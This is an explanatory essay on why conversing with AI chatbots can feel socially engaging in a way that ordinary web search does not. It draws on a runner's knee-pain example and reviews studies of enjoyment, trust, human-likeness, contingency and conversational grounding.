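# Why conversing with an AI chatbot can feel socially engaging in ways that ordinary search does not

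## Searching and conversing: the difference to be explained

Search engines and AI chatbots both take a typed question and return something to read, yet many people find that using a chatbot feels like talking to someone, while using a search engine feels like operating a tool. Ordinary search means typing a query and getting a ranked list of links to pages that other people wrote, with no generated answer. A chatbot is software that replies to messages in connected natural language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, from July 2026, reports that 95% of ChatGPT users also use Google, so the difference in feeling is unlikely to arise because different people use each tool. Much of it presumably comes from the exchange itself.

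### One sore knee, two exchanges

Suppose a runner's knee has started to hurt after runs. With ordinary search, the runner types "knee pain after running", which is fairly long for a search query. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) cites an older log of roughly 15 million queries to Microsoft's MSN search engine, in which the average query had 2.4 words and 90.3% had fewer than five. The search engine returns a page of links, such as a hospital's page on runner's knee, a physiotherapy clinic's blog, a forum thread and perhaps a shop that sells braces. Each link has a title, an address and a line or two of extracted text, none of it written for this runner.

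The runner opens two of the pages, learns that pain around the kneecap and pain on the outer side of the knee tend to have different causes, and goes back to type "front knee pain stairs running". This produces a new list, and a third query, "runner's knee how long rest", produces another. The search engine may well have stored all three queries, and Google's personalisation setting affects autocomplete suggestions, among other things, according to its help pages. But the third list does not refer to the earlier searches, so the runner has to remember what has been ruled out and why the stairs mattered.

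With a chatbot, the first message will probably be longer than a search query, something like "My knee has been hurting after runs for two weeks, mostly going down stairs. Should I stop running?" The chatbot replies with a few paragraphs that open with a line of sympathy, explain that this pattern often goes with irritation around the kneecap, suggest running less for a while, and end by asking where exactly it hurts and whether the runner's training has changed. The software keeps both the message and the reply.

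The runner answers, "Under the kneecap. I went from 10 to 25 km a week." This would be close to useless as a search query, but it works as a second turn in a conversation. The next reply addresses the jump in distance, suggests a gentler increase and some strengthening exercises, and lists swelling or locking of the joint as reasons to see a doctor. Then the runner types, "I have a half marathon in six weeks, is that off?" The third reply can take account of the stairs, the kneecap and the 25 km, even though none of them are in the third message, because the system now has the whole transcript. Many chatbots also save the transcript, or notes drawn from it, for later conversations.

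A large language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to compute which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Developers train it further so that the likely continuation of a user's message is a helpful reply, which the chatbot produces piece by piece. The text the model continues includes the conversation so far. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave 22 people health questions and a screen with web search on one side and a chatbot on the other. Their software sent the entire chat history to the model with every new message. Resending the transcript in this way can by itself explain the chatbot's apparent memory in the knee conversation.

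### What differs between them

The most visible difference is in what the user types. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, whereas a traditional search query has two to four. People also adjust their wording when they switch between search and chat. In the study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, two participants said they used keywords for search and full questions for chat, and seven more did so without mentioning it. This is a habit that the technology does not require. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), only 21% of a sample of 1,000 real queries to a Danish system that generates answers from documents were well-formed sentences, and the median length was 5.5 words. The habit may still affect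 how the exchange feels, because a question such as "Should I stop running?" addresses somebody in a way that "knee pain after running" does not.

Search results and chatbot replies differ in authorship. A results page may list a hospital, a clinic and an anonymous forum user, and the reader has to choose among them. In the health study, 14 of the 22 participants paid attention to where web articles came from, but only when using search, because the chatbot gave no sources by default. Current chatbots often give links and run web searches themselves. About 6% of replies in the donated conversations involved a web search, and Amani and colleagues found that this share was rising on all four platforms. Even when a chatbot searches the web, it combines what it finds into one reply in a single voice.

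That voice often uses the first person and often suggests a role. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of wording: the pronoun "I", phrases such as "I understand" or "I feel", and names, personas and emojis. A results page can contain "I" too, in the forum thread for instance, but there the word refers to the person who wrote the post. In the chatbot's reply, it seems to refer to whatever the runner is talking to. Because the reply explains, recommends and warns, it reads like the words of an adviser, such as a coach or a physiotherapist, while the list of links reads more like a catalogue.

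The remaining differences are in how the exchange develops. The chatbot's replies build on earlier turns, which researchers call contingency, and some of them ask the user questions. *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of research on such systems, treats both as marks of conversation. It uses the term "memory" for the ability to refer to and use earlier statements, and "mixed initiative" for an exchange that either side can steer. In ordinary search the initiative stays almost entirely with the user, so a great deal depends on getting the first query right, according to the survey. The runner who forgets to mention stairs gets worse links and may never learn why, whereas the chatbot might have asked for the missing detail.

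Not every chatbot exchange has all of these features. Participants in the health study repeatedly reworked their search queries but mostly typed entirely new questions into the chat, so much of the chatbot's ability to build on earlier turns went unused. A single question and generated answer already has the single voice and perhaps the "I", but little conversation. Comparing a chatbot with a search engine makes the social feeling hard to explain because six things change at once: the sentences, the single voice, the links between turns, the first person, the questions back to the user and the apparent role. To find out which of them matters, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others constant.

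### What counts as a social reaction

Three terms cover most of what researchers measure here, and they are easy to confuse. Anthropomorphism is when a user attributes human traits, such as intentions, feelings or a personality, to something that is not human. Ferrario and colleagues distinguish this from the cues that encourage it. The distinction matters because a chatbot can repeatedly produce "I understand" without the user attributing any human traits to it.

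Social presence is the sense of being with another party during an exchange through a medium. The idea grew out of work on telecommunications in the 1970s, when the other party was a person, and it has since gained several meanings. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, list among these meanings a quality of the medium itself and the one-sided relationship that audiences form with performers. They prefer the term "medium-as-social-actor presence" for the case in which the technology itself seems to be the other party. This is the sense that matters for chatbots, and according to Lombard and Xu it can occur with or without the user's conscious awareness.

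A social response is behaviour that people normally direct at other people, such as greeting, thanking or confiding, whatever the user believes about the system. The runner who types "thanks, that helps" is responding socially. Presence and social responses often occur together, but Lombard and Xu note that presence need not lead to any outward social behaviour. The reverse also seems possible, since someone may type "please" out of habit, with no sense of company. Counting polite words is therefore a weak way to measure what users feel, and asking users about their feelings does not reliably predict what they will do.

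Social engagement, then, is reacting to the system as a party to the exchange. Enjoyment, trust, belief that the system has a mind, and attachment often accompany it, but each of the five can occur alone. Someone shouting in capitals at a customer-service bot is socially engaged, but may be miserable, distrust every answer, know that the bot is a program and hope never to use it again. A runner can enjoy an hour of browsing pictures of shoes on a results page without any of the other four. In the study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, one participant scanning web results saw the name of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, and trusted it as a good source without needing a conversational partner. Someone who has read about AI but never used a language model can believe that such models may have experiences. And a runner who cannot throw away a broken stopwatch is attached to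 it without reacting to it socially.

The five mix in chatbot use, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. A participant in the same health study said of the chatbot, "I've kind of taken a liking to it now", and explained that it was easy to use and gave concise answers. The same participant also thought its answers more reliable, but got that task wrong. This is evidence of liking and misplaced trust, but the remarks give no sign that the participant felt the chatbot was a social partner. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, similarly found that people's experience of interacting with artificial agents can resemble their experience with humans, but that they attribute fewer social qualities to the agents and have less moral concern for them.

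### Search engines that now converse

The two knee exchanges would once have represented two different companies' products, but by late 2026 that is no longer so, because Google places short generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links on many results pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives two estimates from July of how many queries produce them, 43% from the analytics firm Similarweb and 48% from Semrush, another analytics firm. The rates are higher for queries that seek information, as the runner's does. Google said in June that AI Overviews reached more than 2.5 billion people a month, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

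AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search, goes further. It splits a question into subtopics, searches for all of them at once and writes up the result. The user can then ask follow-up questions or return to the conversation another day. Google's May 2026 announcement, *A new era for AI Search*, reports that AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users. It also says that people can ask a follow-up directly from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode with the context kept. People appear to bring conversational habits to the format. According to Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S*, the average AI Mode query is three times as long as a traditional one, and "I" is the third most common opening word, after "what" and "how". "They're asking the question that they really have," Google's head of search, Liz Reid, told the broadcaster GBH in *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026).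 Google has encouraged this by design. Its *A closer look inside AI Mode* describes an interface that invites longer inputs and uses moving elements to show that Google is "thinking".

All these figures on AI Mode use come from the company that sells it, and outside data suggest a smaller role. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode made up 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data for October, although prompts per session had more than doubled since January. A billion people may try a feature in a given month and still do most of their searching another way. PPC Land's *Google I/O 2026* noted that Google had not made AI Mode the default at its May conference, and the redesigned search box still returns a range of results.

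The runner could type four keywords into Google, read a generated summary, skip past it to the clinic's blog, then go back and ask the summary a question about stairs, all in two minutes on one website. "Ordinary search" therefore has to mean a query answered by a ranked list with no generated text, whichever company runs it. Once the runner asks the follow-up and gets a reply, the exchange counts as chatbot use, even on a Google page. An AI Overview that the user reads but doesn't reply to falls in between, because it has generated prose in one voice but no second turn. Research findings about "Google users" from 2022 and 2026 may likewise concern quite different activities, depending on what appeared on the participants' screens.

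## What users say and what comparisons with search have measured

Some people who use AI chatbots describe the experience as talking to somebody. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) paid people to learn about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google and to keep a diary of the process. The ChatGPT diaries include remarks that it felt "as if I am having a conversation" and "as though I was getting a nutritional coach for free." The paper gives no count of such remarks, which come from a group of only 14 people. The same diaries contain plenty of complaints, mostly practical. One user didn't know how to measure food in grams, and another wanted to see a real nutrition label but got only a description.

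Even the praise is partly practical. A nutrition coach is company but also works out what the client should eat, normally for a fee, so the words "for free" suggest that the writer was thinking of the service too.

A survey gives a rough ranking of such reasons. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) asked 173 Americans why they would prefer ChatGPT to Google and let them choose any number of reasons. The list included "It feels more human-like" and "I feel more engaged and understood", along with ease, speed, clarity and tailored answers. Tailored answers were the most common choice both among people who used the two tools daily and among those who used ChatGPT less often. Clearer answers came second for the daily users, and speed came second for the others. When asked separately about design, respondents overall most often chose responsiveness and the flow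 of the interaction, but the lighter users of ChatGPT most often chose its lack of advertisements.

So the reasons that were clearly about company were not the most popular. But several of the popular reasons could be social or practical. A tailored answer saves reading, and it can also feel like attention. "Interaction flow" might mean that the exchange resembles a conversation, or only that users don't have to open several browser tabs. Yazan and colleagues also summarise earlier research by Yang and colleagues, in which people who preferred a conversational assistant to web search gave low effort and natural, interactive dialogue as their main reasons. Users seem to experience the social and practical benefits together, and asking them for reasons will probably not separate the two.

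### Enjoyment and satisfaction in experiments

*ChatGPT vs. Google* (Xu, Feng and Chen, 2023) reports one of the first experiments to give people the same tasks to do with either a chatbot or a search engine. The researchers built one website that imitated ChatGPT, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, and another that imitated Google, using results from Google's own search service. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the two. After they removed people who failed attention checks, 48 remained in the chatbot group and 47 in the search group, all in the United States.

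The participants had to find the name and age of the first woman in space, list five websites for booking a flight from Phoenix to Cincinnati, and check three statements about the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. They then rated the tool on seven-point scales. The chatbot group reported more enjoyment (5.87 against 4.74) and satisfaction (6.06 against 5.27), and found the tool more useful. Trust was almost the same in both groups (5.38 and 5.30).

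The chatbot group was also much faster, reporting 11.35 minutes for the three tasks against 18.75 minutes in the search group. The server logs, which exclude the time people spent writing up their answers, show a wider gap of 5.79 against 14.95 minutes. Overall accuracy was about equal, but on the fact-checking task the chatbot group scored 5.83 out of 10 and the search group 8.37. About 71% of the chatbot users accepted a statement that gave the wrong closing date for the summit. Chatbot users had not rated their tool as less trustworthy than search users rated theirs. Enjoyment and trust are therefore poor guides to whether the answers were right.

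The wording of the questionnaire matters more for understanding social engagement than the size of the gap. Xu and colleagues measured enjoyment by asking whether using the tool was enjoyable, fun and interesting. The questionnaire has no item on company, human-likeness or the presence of another party. Someone who finished a dull task in two-thirds of the time could agree with all three enjoyment statements without any sense of a partner.

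The study included a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants noticed the difference between the conditions. It combined two statements, one saying that the tool had a conversation interface and one, scored in reverse, saying that it resembled a traditional search engine. The chatbot group averaged 5.61 and the search group 4.64, a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. But the midpoint of the scale is 4, so people who had used an imitation of Google leaned slightly towards rating it as conversational and unlike a traditional search engine. Perhaps the imitation looked unfamiliar, or perhaps some of them took "conversation interface" to mean any box that one types into. Either way, the two groups may have differed less in their sense of conversing than one would expect from the two screens.

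GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, so the speeds and error rates are a limited guide to current products. The result on enjoyment has held up better. Schätzle, Walenta and colleagues (2026), in *From Search to Dialogue*, had 120 people use ChatGPT and Google, in random order, to learn about the Omo River in Ethiopia and the okapi, a forest relative of the giraffe. Each session lasted at least five minutes and ended with a quiz. Participants rated their experience at 5.10 out of seven with ChatGPT and 4.47 with Google, and their satisfaction with the learning at 5.88 and 5.47 respectively.

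Every participant used both tools, so differences between chatbot users and search users cannot explain the result. The five-minute minimum also rules out the simplest version of the idea that people like chatbots because they save time, although reading a summary for five minutes may still be easier than picking through web pages for as long. The gaps are smaller than in the 2023 experiment. The equal minimum time may be part of the reason, but this is only a guess because the measures and tasks also differ.

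Schätzle and colleagues call human-like interaction "a key driver of user experience" and think it likely explains ChatGPT's higher scores. Their questionnaire can't support this explanation because it had no question about how human-like either tool seemed. The experience scale uses eight pairs of opposites, such as "obstructive" and "supportive", to measure how efficient, clear, stimulating and original a product is. The satisfaction scale covers such things as gaining new skills. They also report that ChatGPT improved learning, but the link is indirect. People who were more satisfied ticked "I do not know" less often, and people who ticked it less often got more answers right. The simple correlation between using ChatGPT and the number of correct answers was close to zero (-0.049).

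In other comparisons, people rated chatbots less favorably. Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *A New Era of Online Search?*, tracked a representative sample of 1,526 people in the US as they did practical search tasks with ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users were faster and more likely to find the right solution, yet participants on the whole said they preferred Google. PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* describes seven studies with more than 10,000 participants, in which people who had learned about a topic from a language model felt they had learned less than people who had followed links. This seems to conflict with the higher learning satisfaction for ChatGPT in the okapi experiment, but people may be pleased with a session and still suspect they won't remember much of it. People don't always prefer chatbots to search, and how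 much they like them seems to depend on the task and on what researchers ask.

### Who finds ChatGPT human-like

The survey by Yazan and colleagues is more relevant to social engagement, because its 173 respondents rated how far they agreed that ChatGPT "has a personality or human-like qualities", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The 113 who used both ChatGPT and Google every day averaged 3.97. The other 60, who used Google daily but ChatGPT only weekly or monthly, averaged 3.03, almost exactly neutral, although more of them agreed (40%) than disagreed (28%). The daily ChatGPT users also trusted ChatGPT more, at 4.30 against 3.47.

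The survey then asked whether people would choose ChatGPT for being "more human-like and personal" even if it sometimes misled them. Daily users of both tools leaned towards yes, with an average of 3.52, and the others leaned towards no, with 2.72. The first figure doesn't clearly show that people want company enough to accept less accuracy, because the same daily users gave nearly identical answers when the reason offered was ease of use (3.54) or conversation (3.48). They may not have weighed the three reasons separately, and may just have meant that they like ChatGPT and can live with some mistakes. The question was also hypothetical, so nobody had to give up any accuracy to answer it.

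People who used only Google daily were significantly more willing to accept errors for human-likeness (2.72) than for ease of use (2.38). If ChatGPT offered them only convenience, one would expect ease of use to score at least as high. This slightly favours the idea of a separate social attraction, although the group's average answers leaned against accepting errors for either benefit.

None of this shows what causes what, because the respondents decided for themselves how often to use ChatGPT. Frequent use may make it seem more human-like, as people get used to its manner and it accumulates details about them. Or people who find it human-like from the start may come back more often. Some people may also be enthusiastic about new technology in general, and so both use it more and rate it more generously on everything. Neither this survey nor a larger one of the same kind could distinguish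 between these explanations. Following the same people from their first week with a chatbot would help, as would randomly assigning some of them to use it daily.

The survey also measured human-likeness with a single question, which makes the result harder to interpret. "A personality or human-like qualities" covers a friendly writing style, a consistent character and the impression that somebody is there, so two people who both tick "somewhat agree" may mean different things. With several questions, researchers could check whether the answers were consistent. Yazan and colleagues chose single questions to keep the survey short, and recommend longer questionnaires for later work. In the questionnaire printed with the paper, the human-likeness question is also only about ChatGPT. Google would presumably have scored lower, but the survey has no Google score for comparison.

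### Eight days of diaries

In the diary experiment, Mittal and colleagues avoided self-selection, at least at the start, by randomly assigning 40 people to ChatGPT and 40 to Google. For eight weekdays, participants spent at least ten minutes each morning on some part of nutrition and meal planning, such as macronutrients or eating well while travelling, and then wrote about how they had looked for information. The Google users added "-ai" to every query to remove Google's generated summaries, so the comparison was with ordinary search.

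In the ChatGPT diaries, 32.65% of entries described opening with a narrow or personal query, compared with 3.57% in the Google diaries. One ChatGPT user asked how much of each nutrient to eat and gave a rough height, weight and activity level. A Google user with a similar question searched for the amounts recommended in a balanced meal. Some ChatGPT users continued an old conversation or found that the system had kept their details from the day before.

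Mittal and colleagues suggest that the chat window prompts people to behave as they would in a social encounter, and they connect the personal queries with the remarks about conversation and coaching. They may well be right, but people may also tell a chatbot their weight simply because doing so gets a better answer, which it mostly doesn't with a search engine. People enter their weight into online calorie calculators too, and few would consider that social behaviour. The figures also count diary entries rather than people, so five participants, with seven analysed days each, could have written all 32 of the narrow openings in the ChatGPT group.

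Some of the most social passages in the diaries are unhappy ones. One participant asked ChatGPT whether people should see a doctor before making major changes to their diet and was told that this was good but not necessary. The participant disagreed, became "more direct", asked whether it was okay for ChatGPT to give such advice, got a reply that seemed evasive, and "just left the chat". Another wrote that ChatGPT was "eager" to supply a sample meal plan, and added, "I declined." People who dislike a search result usually scroll past it. These two treated the output as advice they could dispute or an offer they could turn down, which is social engagement, though plainly not a pleasant experience. The first exchange would lower a satisfaction score, even though it is better evidence of a social reaction than most of the praise.

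The writers ended their searches satisfied in 88% of the ChatGPT entries and 89% of the Google entries. The ChatGPT users also described having to work to keep the system on the subject and get its answer in a usable form, which search had mostly not required of them.

At the end, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 on a knowledge test and the Google group 12.86. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.069). That value is consistent with a one-sided test, which checks only whether ChatGPT users learned less. A two-sided test of the same data would give about 0.14. The Google group did better on two questions, about reading a nutrition label and comparing sources of protein, but the researchers tested nine such questions separately, and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The experiment does not establish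 whether chatting harmed learning.

Dropout weakens all of these comparisons. Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group finished, compared with 21 of the 40 in the Google group. Mittal and colleagues note that this difference is not statistically significant but see it as consistent with a worse experience in the ChatGPT group. However, the people who left voluntarily mostly blamed the diary, with its daily writing and screenshots, and the researchers removed others for poor entries. Random assignment made the original groups comparable, but it could not ensure that the people who stayed were comparable too. If the people most annoyed by ChatGPT left, the remaining diaries overstate how much people liked it. If those who found the chat most natural left because they saw no point in documenting it, the diaries may understate the social side. The quotations are still good evidence that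 some people react in these ways, but the percentages are much weaker evidence of how common those reactions are.

### Saved effort as an explanation

Convenience alone could explain much of what these studies found. A chatbot does most of the work of finding, reading and reconciling pages. People tend to like things that spare them work, so they would rate the chatbot as more enjoyable and satisfying even if its manner were impersonal. Users who say it feels like talking to someone may just be describing this convenience, because before the internet the easiest way to find something out was often to ask a person who knew.

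*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) summarises an experiment by Stadler and colleagues in which 91 German university students researched a question with either ChatGPT or Google and then wrote a recommendation. The ChatGPT group reported significantly less mental effort but made weaker arguments, so some of the effort it avoided would have been useful.

A better test is a case where the chatbot doesn't save effort. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to pick an event they would like to attend from a catalogue of about 4,000, with a chance of winning real tickets. One group used drop-down filters and a simple search box, one used a chatbot that could recommend only events from the catalogue, and one had both. The filters are not quite ordinary search as defined here, but they returned a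 plain list with no generated text. This time the chat was slower, averaging 3.57 minutes against 2.75 for the filters. The chat users were also less satisfied with both the event they chose (5.32 against 5.88 out of seven) and the search process.

Allu and Kagan give two reasons. Chat users couldn't see what the catalogue contained, so they asked for whatever they imagined might be in it, and they put so much effort into typing requests that they looked less carefully at the results. Chat mainly harmed people who were browsing. Those who wanted a particular artist, venue or team did about as well with the chat as with the filters. Results didn't differ significantly between an older model and newer ones that were presumably better at conversation.

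People liked the chatbot less even though it had all the features of a conversation, including free wording, replies that took account of recent messages and a written answer from a single source. This fits the convenience account well, because people were more satisfied with the chatbot when it reduced the work of looking up facts about space travel and less satisfied when it added to the work of choosing a concert. The large US study by Kaiser and colleagues fits less well, because people got faster and better results from ChatGPT but still preferred Google. They may have preferred Google because it was familiar or because they wanted to see the sources. Convenience, at least when measured by speed and success, doesn't fully determine which tool people prefer.

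The ticket experiment shows that conversation does not guarantee satisfaction, but it leaves open whether the chat users felt that they were dealing with somebody. They might have felt this strongly and still been irritated, as a customer can be with a chatty but unhelpful shop assistant. Convenience also seems insufficient to explain the social feeling. A pocket calculator saves its user more work on long division than any chatbot could, yet people don't generally report that using one feels like being with a mathematician.

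### Measuring the sense of a partner

The direct way to test whether chatbots feel more social than search would be to give users of both the same social presence scale, which measures how strongly people feel they are dealing with another party. No published study appears to have done this with a language-model chatbot and an ordinary search engine. The experiments with the largest samples and the best tracking measured speed, accuracy, preference and learning, and the smaller ones also measured enjoyment, satisfaction and trust.

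The closest comparison is a survey on health questions, *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*. Respondents rated language models as more human-like than search engines but less useful and less relevant, and trusted the two about equally. This suggests that high ratings for human-likeness are more than a side effect of finding a tool useful, since search engines would then have been rated as more human-like too. Still, respondents were giving general impressions rather than describing an exchange they had just had, and someone can call a system human-like without feeling that they are in its company.

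Earlier research found that people who look things up with a search engine become overconfident about their own knowledge, as if they had known the answers all along. *Mind or Machine?* reports two experiments on whether the same happens with a digital agent that people query conversationally. Using the agent did not raise people's estimates of their own mental abilities, and in the second experiment a version with human features may even have lowered them. One interpretation is that people credit what they learn from a conversation to somebody else, as they would after asking a colleague, whereas a search engine feels more like an extension of their own memory. That would be indirect evidence that users feel they are dealing with a partner, obtained without asking them about it. But an agent might also just make it more obvious where the answer came from, and the effect of the human features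 was tentative.

### An experiment that could separate convenience from company

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the effort of getting an answer independently of how conversational the service is. Easy answers and a conversational manner nearly always come together in practice, but they don't have to. For the runner with the sore knee, researchers could build four versions of the same service, all drawing on the same few pages about knee pain.

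| | No conversation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **The user reads the pages** | A ranked list of links | A chatbot that asks about the knee, then picks out links for the runner to read |
| **The system supplies the answer** | A generated summary in impersonal prose, with no way to reply | A chatbot that asks about the knee, then explains what to do |

Each participant would use one version, chosen at random, and then answer the same questions about social presence, enjoyment, trust and mental effort. If the social feeling is a by-product of convenience, both versions in the bottom row should score higher on social presence than both in the top row, and adding conversation should matter little. If it comes from the conversation, both versions in the right-hand column should score higher, including the chatbot that leaves all the reading to the runner. A mixed result seems quite likely,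 in which saving effort raises enjoyment and conversation raises social presence. The existing studies would then be right about what people enjoy but would have measured very little of what makes a chatbot feel like a person.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. In one of the experiments that PsyPost describes, participants saw the same facts whether they used ChatGPT or Google. Another compared standard Google results with Google's own generated summaries, which kept the brand the same. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) presented the same information as either a generated answer or traditional results, for nine queries on subjects from gun control to vaccine schedules. In *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human-Computer Interaction*, Sundar, Bellur and colleagues added a chat function and a record of past interactions to a film search site. *Humanlike AI Design Increases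 Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) varied a chatbot's warmth through its hidden instructions. The remaining step is to combine fixed content, a controlled amount of work and a social presence scale in one study.

Such a study would need roughly 350 people, about as many as took part in the ticket experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference between the two columns (0.3 standard deviations). Finding out whether conversation matters more when the answer is easy would take considerably more people.

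Keeping the effort equal is harder, because answering a chatbot's questions takes work that the other versions don't require. The researchers could ask everyone for the same details about the knee beforehand, using a form in the versions without conversation, and then check the logged times and the ratings of mental effort. They would also have to word the social questions carefully, because ordinary search can lead to human company. A runner who clicks on a forum thread and reads how a stranger got over the same injury may well feel less alone, so the researchers would need to ask about the stranger and the search engine separately.

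## Replies that depend on what the user said before

When the runner typed "I have a half marathon in six weeks, is that off?", the chatbot's reply could draw on everything the runner had typed before. Contingency is the degree to which a reply depends on the user's latest message and the ones before it. A reply can be highly contingent without using "I" or expressing sympathy, so researchers can study contingency separately from friendly wording. They have done so since the 1990s, mostly with websites, scripted bots and people typing from scripts.

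### Three grades of contingency

The usual scale for how much messages depend on earlier ones comes from the communication researcher Sheizaf Rafaeli. At the lowest grade, two parties send each other messages that take no account of the previous one. At the middle grade, called reactive, each message responds to the last one. At the top grade, called interactive, a message also takes up earlier ones. Rafaeli studied people writing to each other in online groups. *Networked interactivity*, a 1997 paper by Rafaeli and Fay Sudweeks, attributes "a social, binding force" to interactive exchanges. S. Shyam Sundar and others later applied the idea to websites, where one of the parties is a machine.

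An advertisement for car tyres beside the runner's search results would belong to the lowest grade. The results themselves are reactive, because they depend on the query. They remain reactive when the runner refines the query. The runner's new query, "front knee pain stairs running", builds on what the first pages said, but the new list depends only on the new words, apart from any personalisation, which the runner can't see.

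The chatbot's first reply is also just reactive, because there is no earlier exchange for it to draw on. The second has to be more than reactive, because "Under the kneecap. I went from 10 to 25 km a week" means little without the user's first message and the chatbot's question. By the third reply, the exchange is clearly interactive. Someone who asks a chatbot one question and leaves therefore gets the same grade of contingency as someone who types one search query. If contingency contributes much to the social feeling, the feeling should be fairly weak after one reply and grow over the next few. Researchers could check this by asking users the same questions after the first turn and after the fifth.

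Jensen's *‘Interactivity’* describes an older typology, by Bordewijk and Kaam, that sorts media by who supplies the information and who controls its delivery. In "consultation", a provider owns the information and the user requests pieces of it, as on the web. In "conversation", the users supply the information, as on the telephone. The knee chat is partly a consultation, because the general information about knees comes from the provider. But the runner supplies the details about the stairs, the kneecap and the distances, and the advice depends on them. In an ordinary search, the runner supplies little besides the request.

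### Turn-taking and grounding

Besides giving contingent replies, each party to a conversation has to find out whether the other has understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this grounding. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". Clark and Brennan argue that the man had only presented his question when he finished the sentence, and hadn't managed to ask it until she gave him evidence that she understood it. The two need to understand each other only well enough for their current purposes.

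A relevant reply is the most efficient evidence that a message was understood. Questions and answers come in pairs, so whatever follows a question counts as an answer, a request for clarification or a sign that something has gone wrong. When the runner asks "Should I stop running?" and the chatbot suggests running less, the advice is also evidence that the question was understood. Okada (2024), in *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, summarises research showing that a question puts pressure on the recipient to respond and limits what counts as a response. The runner is therefore expected to reply when the chatbot asks where exactly the knee hurts. A results page rarely includes a question for the user to answer, which may be one reason it is easier to leave.

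People also acknowledge what they hear with an "uh huh" or a nod, usually without taking a turn. This is hard to do in typed exchanges, where a badly timed "okay" interrupts the other person, but a chatbot can begin its reply with "That's a big jump in distance." Listeners often repeat the important part, too. According to Clark and Brennan, callers to British directory enquiries who had just received a phone number repeated it back more than 70% of the time. A chatbot can similarly write "going from 10 to 25 km a week" before giving its advice, which lets the runner check that it has the right figures.

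Clarification happens between a question and its answer. If the runner asks whether squats are all right, the chatbot can ask "With weights?" and answer once the runner types "no". Repair happens after a misunderstanding. The runner's "is that off?" could mean "should I cancel it?" or "is that date wrong?", and if the chatbot picks the second meaning, the runner can type "no, I mean should I skip it". That short message is enough because the rest of the conversation still applies.

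A search user has to find and correct misunderstandings alone. If a runner searches for "knee pain" and sees pages about arthritis in older people, the runner gets no clarifying question. They have to notice the mismatch from the titles, work out which word caused it and write a new query that makes sense by itself. Typing "no, the running kind" would produce a list of pages about something else. Search engines give some evidence of how they interpreted a query, such as a suggested spelling, but they leave most of the checking to the user.

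Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes this imbalance in older software. A student using a library database whose prompt began "PLEASE SELECT" typed a polite request to find an author named Octavia Butler, and the system rejected "PLEASE" as an invalid command. The prompt's polite wording had suggested that the system could converse, when it couldn't. Brennan also describes errors that arise when a system accepts ordinary sentences but handles each query independently of earlier ones. She concludes that letting people type or speak ordinary sentences to an interface is not enough to make it conversational.

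Brennan argued that the desktop interfaces of the time, with icons and folders, often supported grounding better than systems that took typed language. Objects stayed on the screen, and each action had a visible result that the user could check and usually undo. The same reasoning fits the ticket experiment, where the filters showed people their options and the chat did not.

Grounding also explains why people can be so brief with a chatbot. Clark and Brennan propose that people try to minimise their combined work in a conversation, so a speaker will often offer a rough version and let the listener help to fix it. A chatbot allows this, within limits, because a vague first message can be repaired in the next turn, whereas a search query has to be good enough before the user presses Enter.

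Whether software can ground anything is disputed. Clark and Brennan define grounding as reaching a mutual belief, and Brennan reserves the term "common ground" for people, who can both be aware that they share knowledge. Okada raises a similar objection about language models and observes that users often seemed to expect shared knowledge that the system lacked. But this may matter less for explaining the user's feeling. The runner cannot directly observe whether a person or a chatbot has understood, and relies on the next reply as evidence. A relevant reply from a chatbot looks like the evidence a person would give, but it can mislead. If the chatbot has mistaken 10 and 25 km for the lengths of single runs, its advice to increase distance more gradually will still sound apt, and the runner may never discover the mistake.

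### The film-search experiment

The most direct test of contingency used a search site without a language model. Sundar and colleagues built five versions of MovieHub, a directory of films from the 1920s to the 1990s, and randomly assigned 110 people from undergraduate classes at a US university to one version each. Participants had to look at six or more films, then recommend two for a fictitious club's classics night.

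The first version showed nothing of the participant's earlier activity. The second listed the last two films the participant had browsed and searched for, and the third listed all of them, as links. The other two versions had the full history plus a live chat with "Alex". The instructions described Alex as "a movie assistant" in one version and as "the robot, an automated movie assistant" in the other. The same person typed Alex's messages in both, using the same script and not knowing which description the participant had read.

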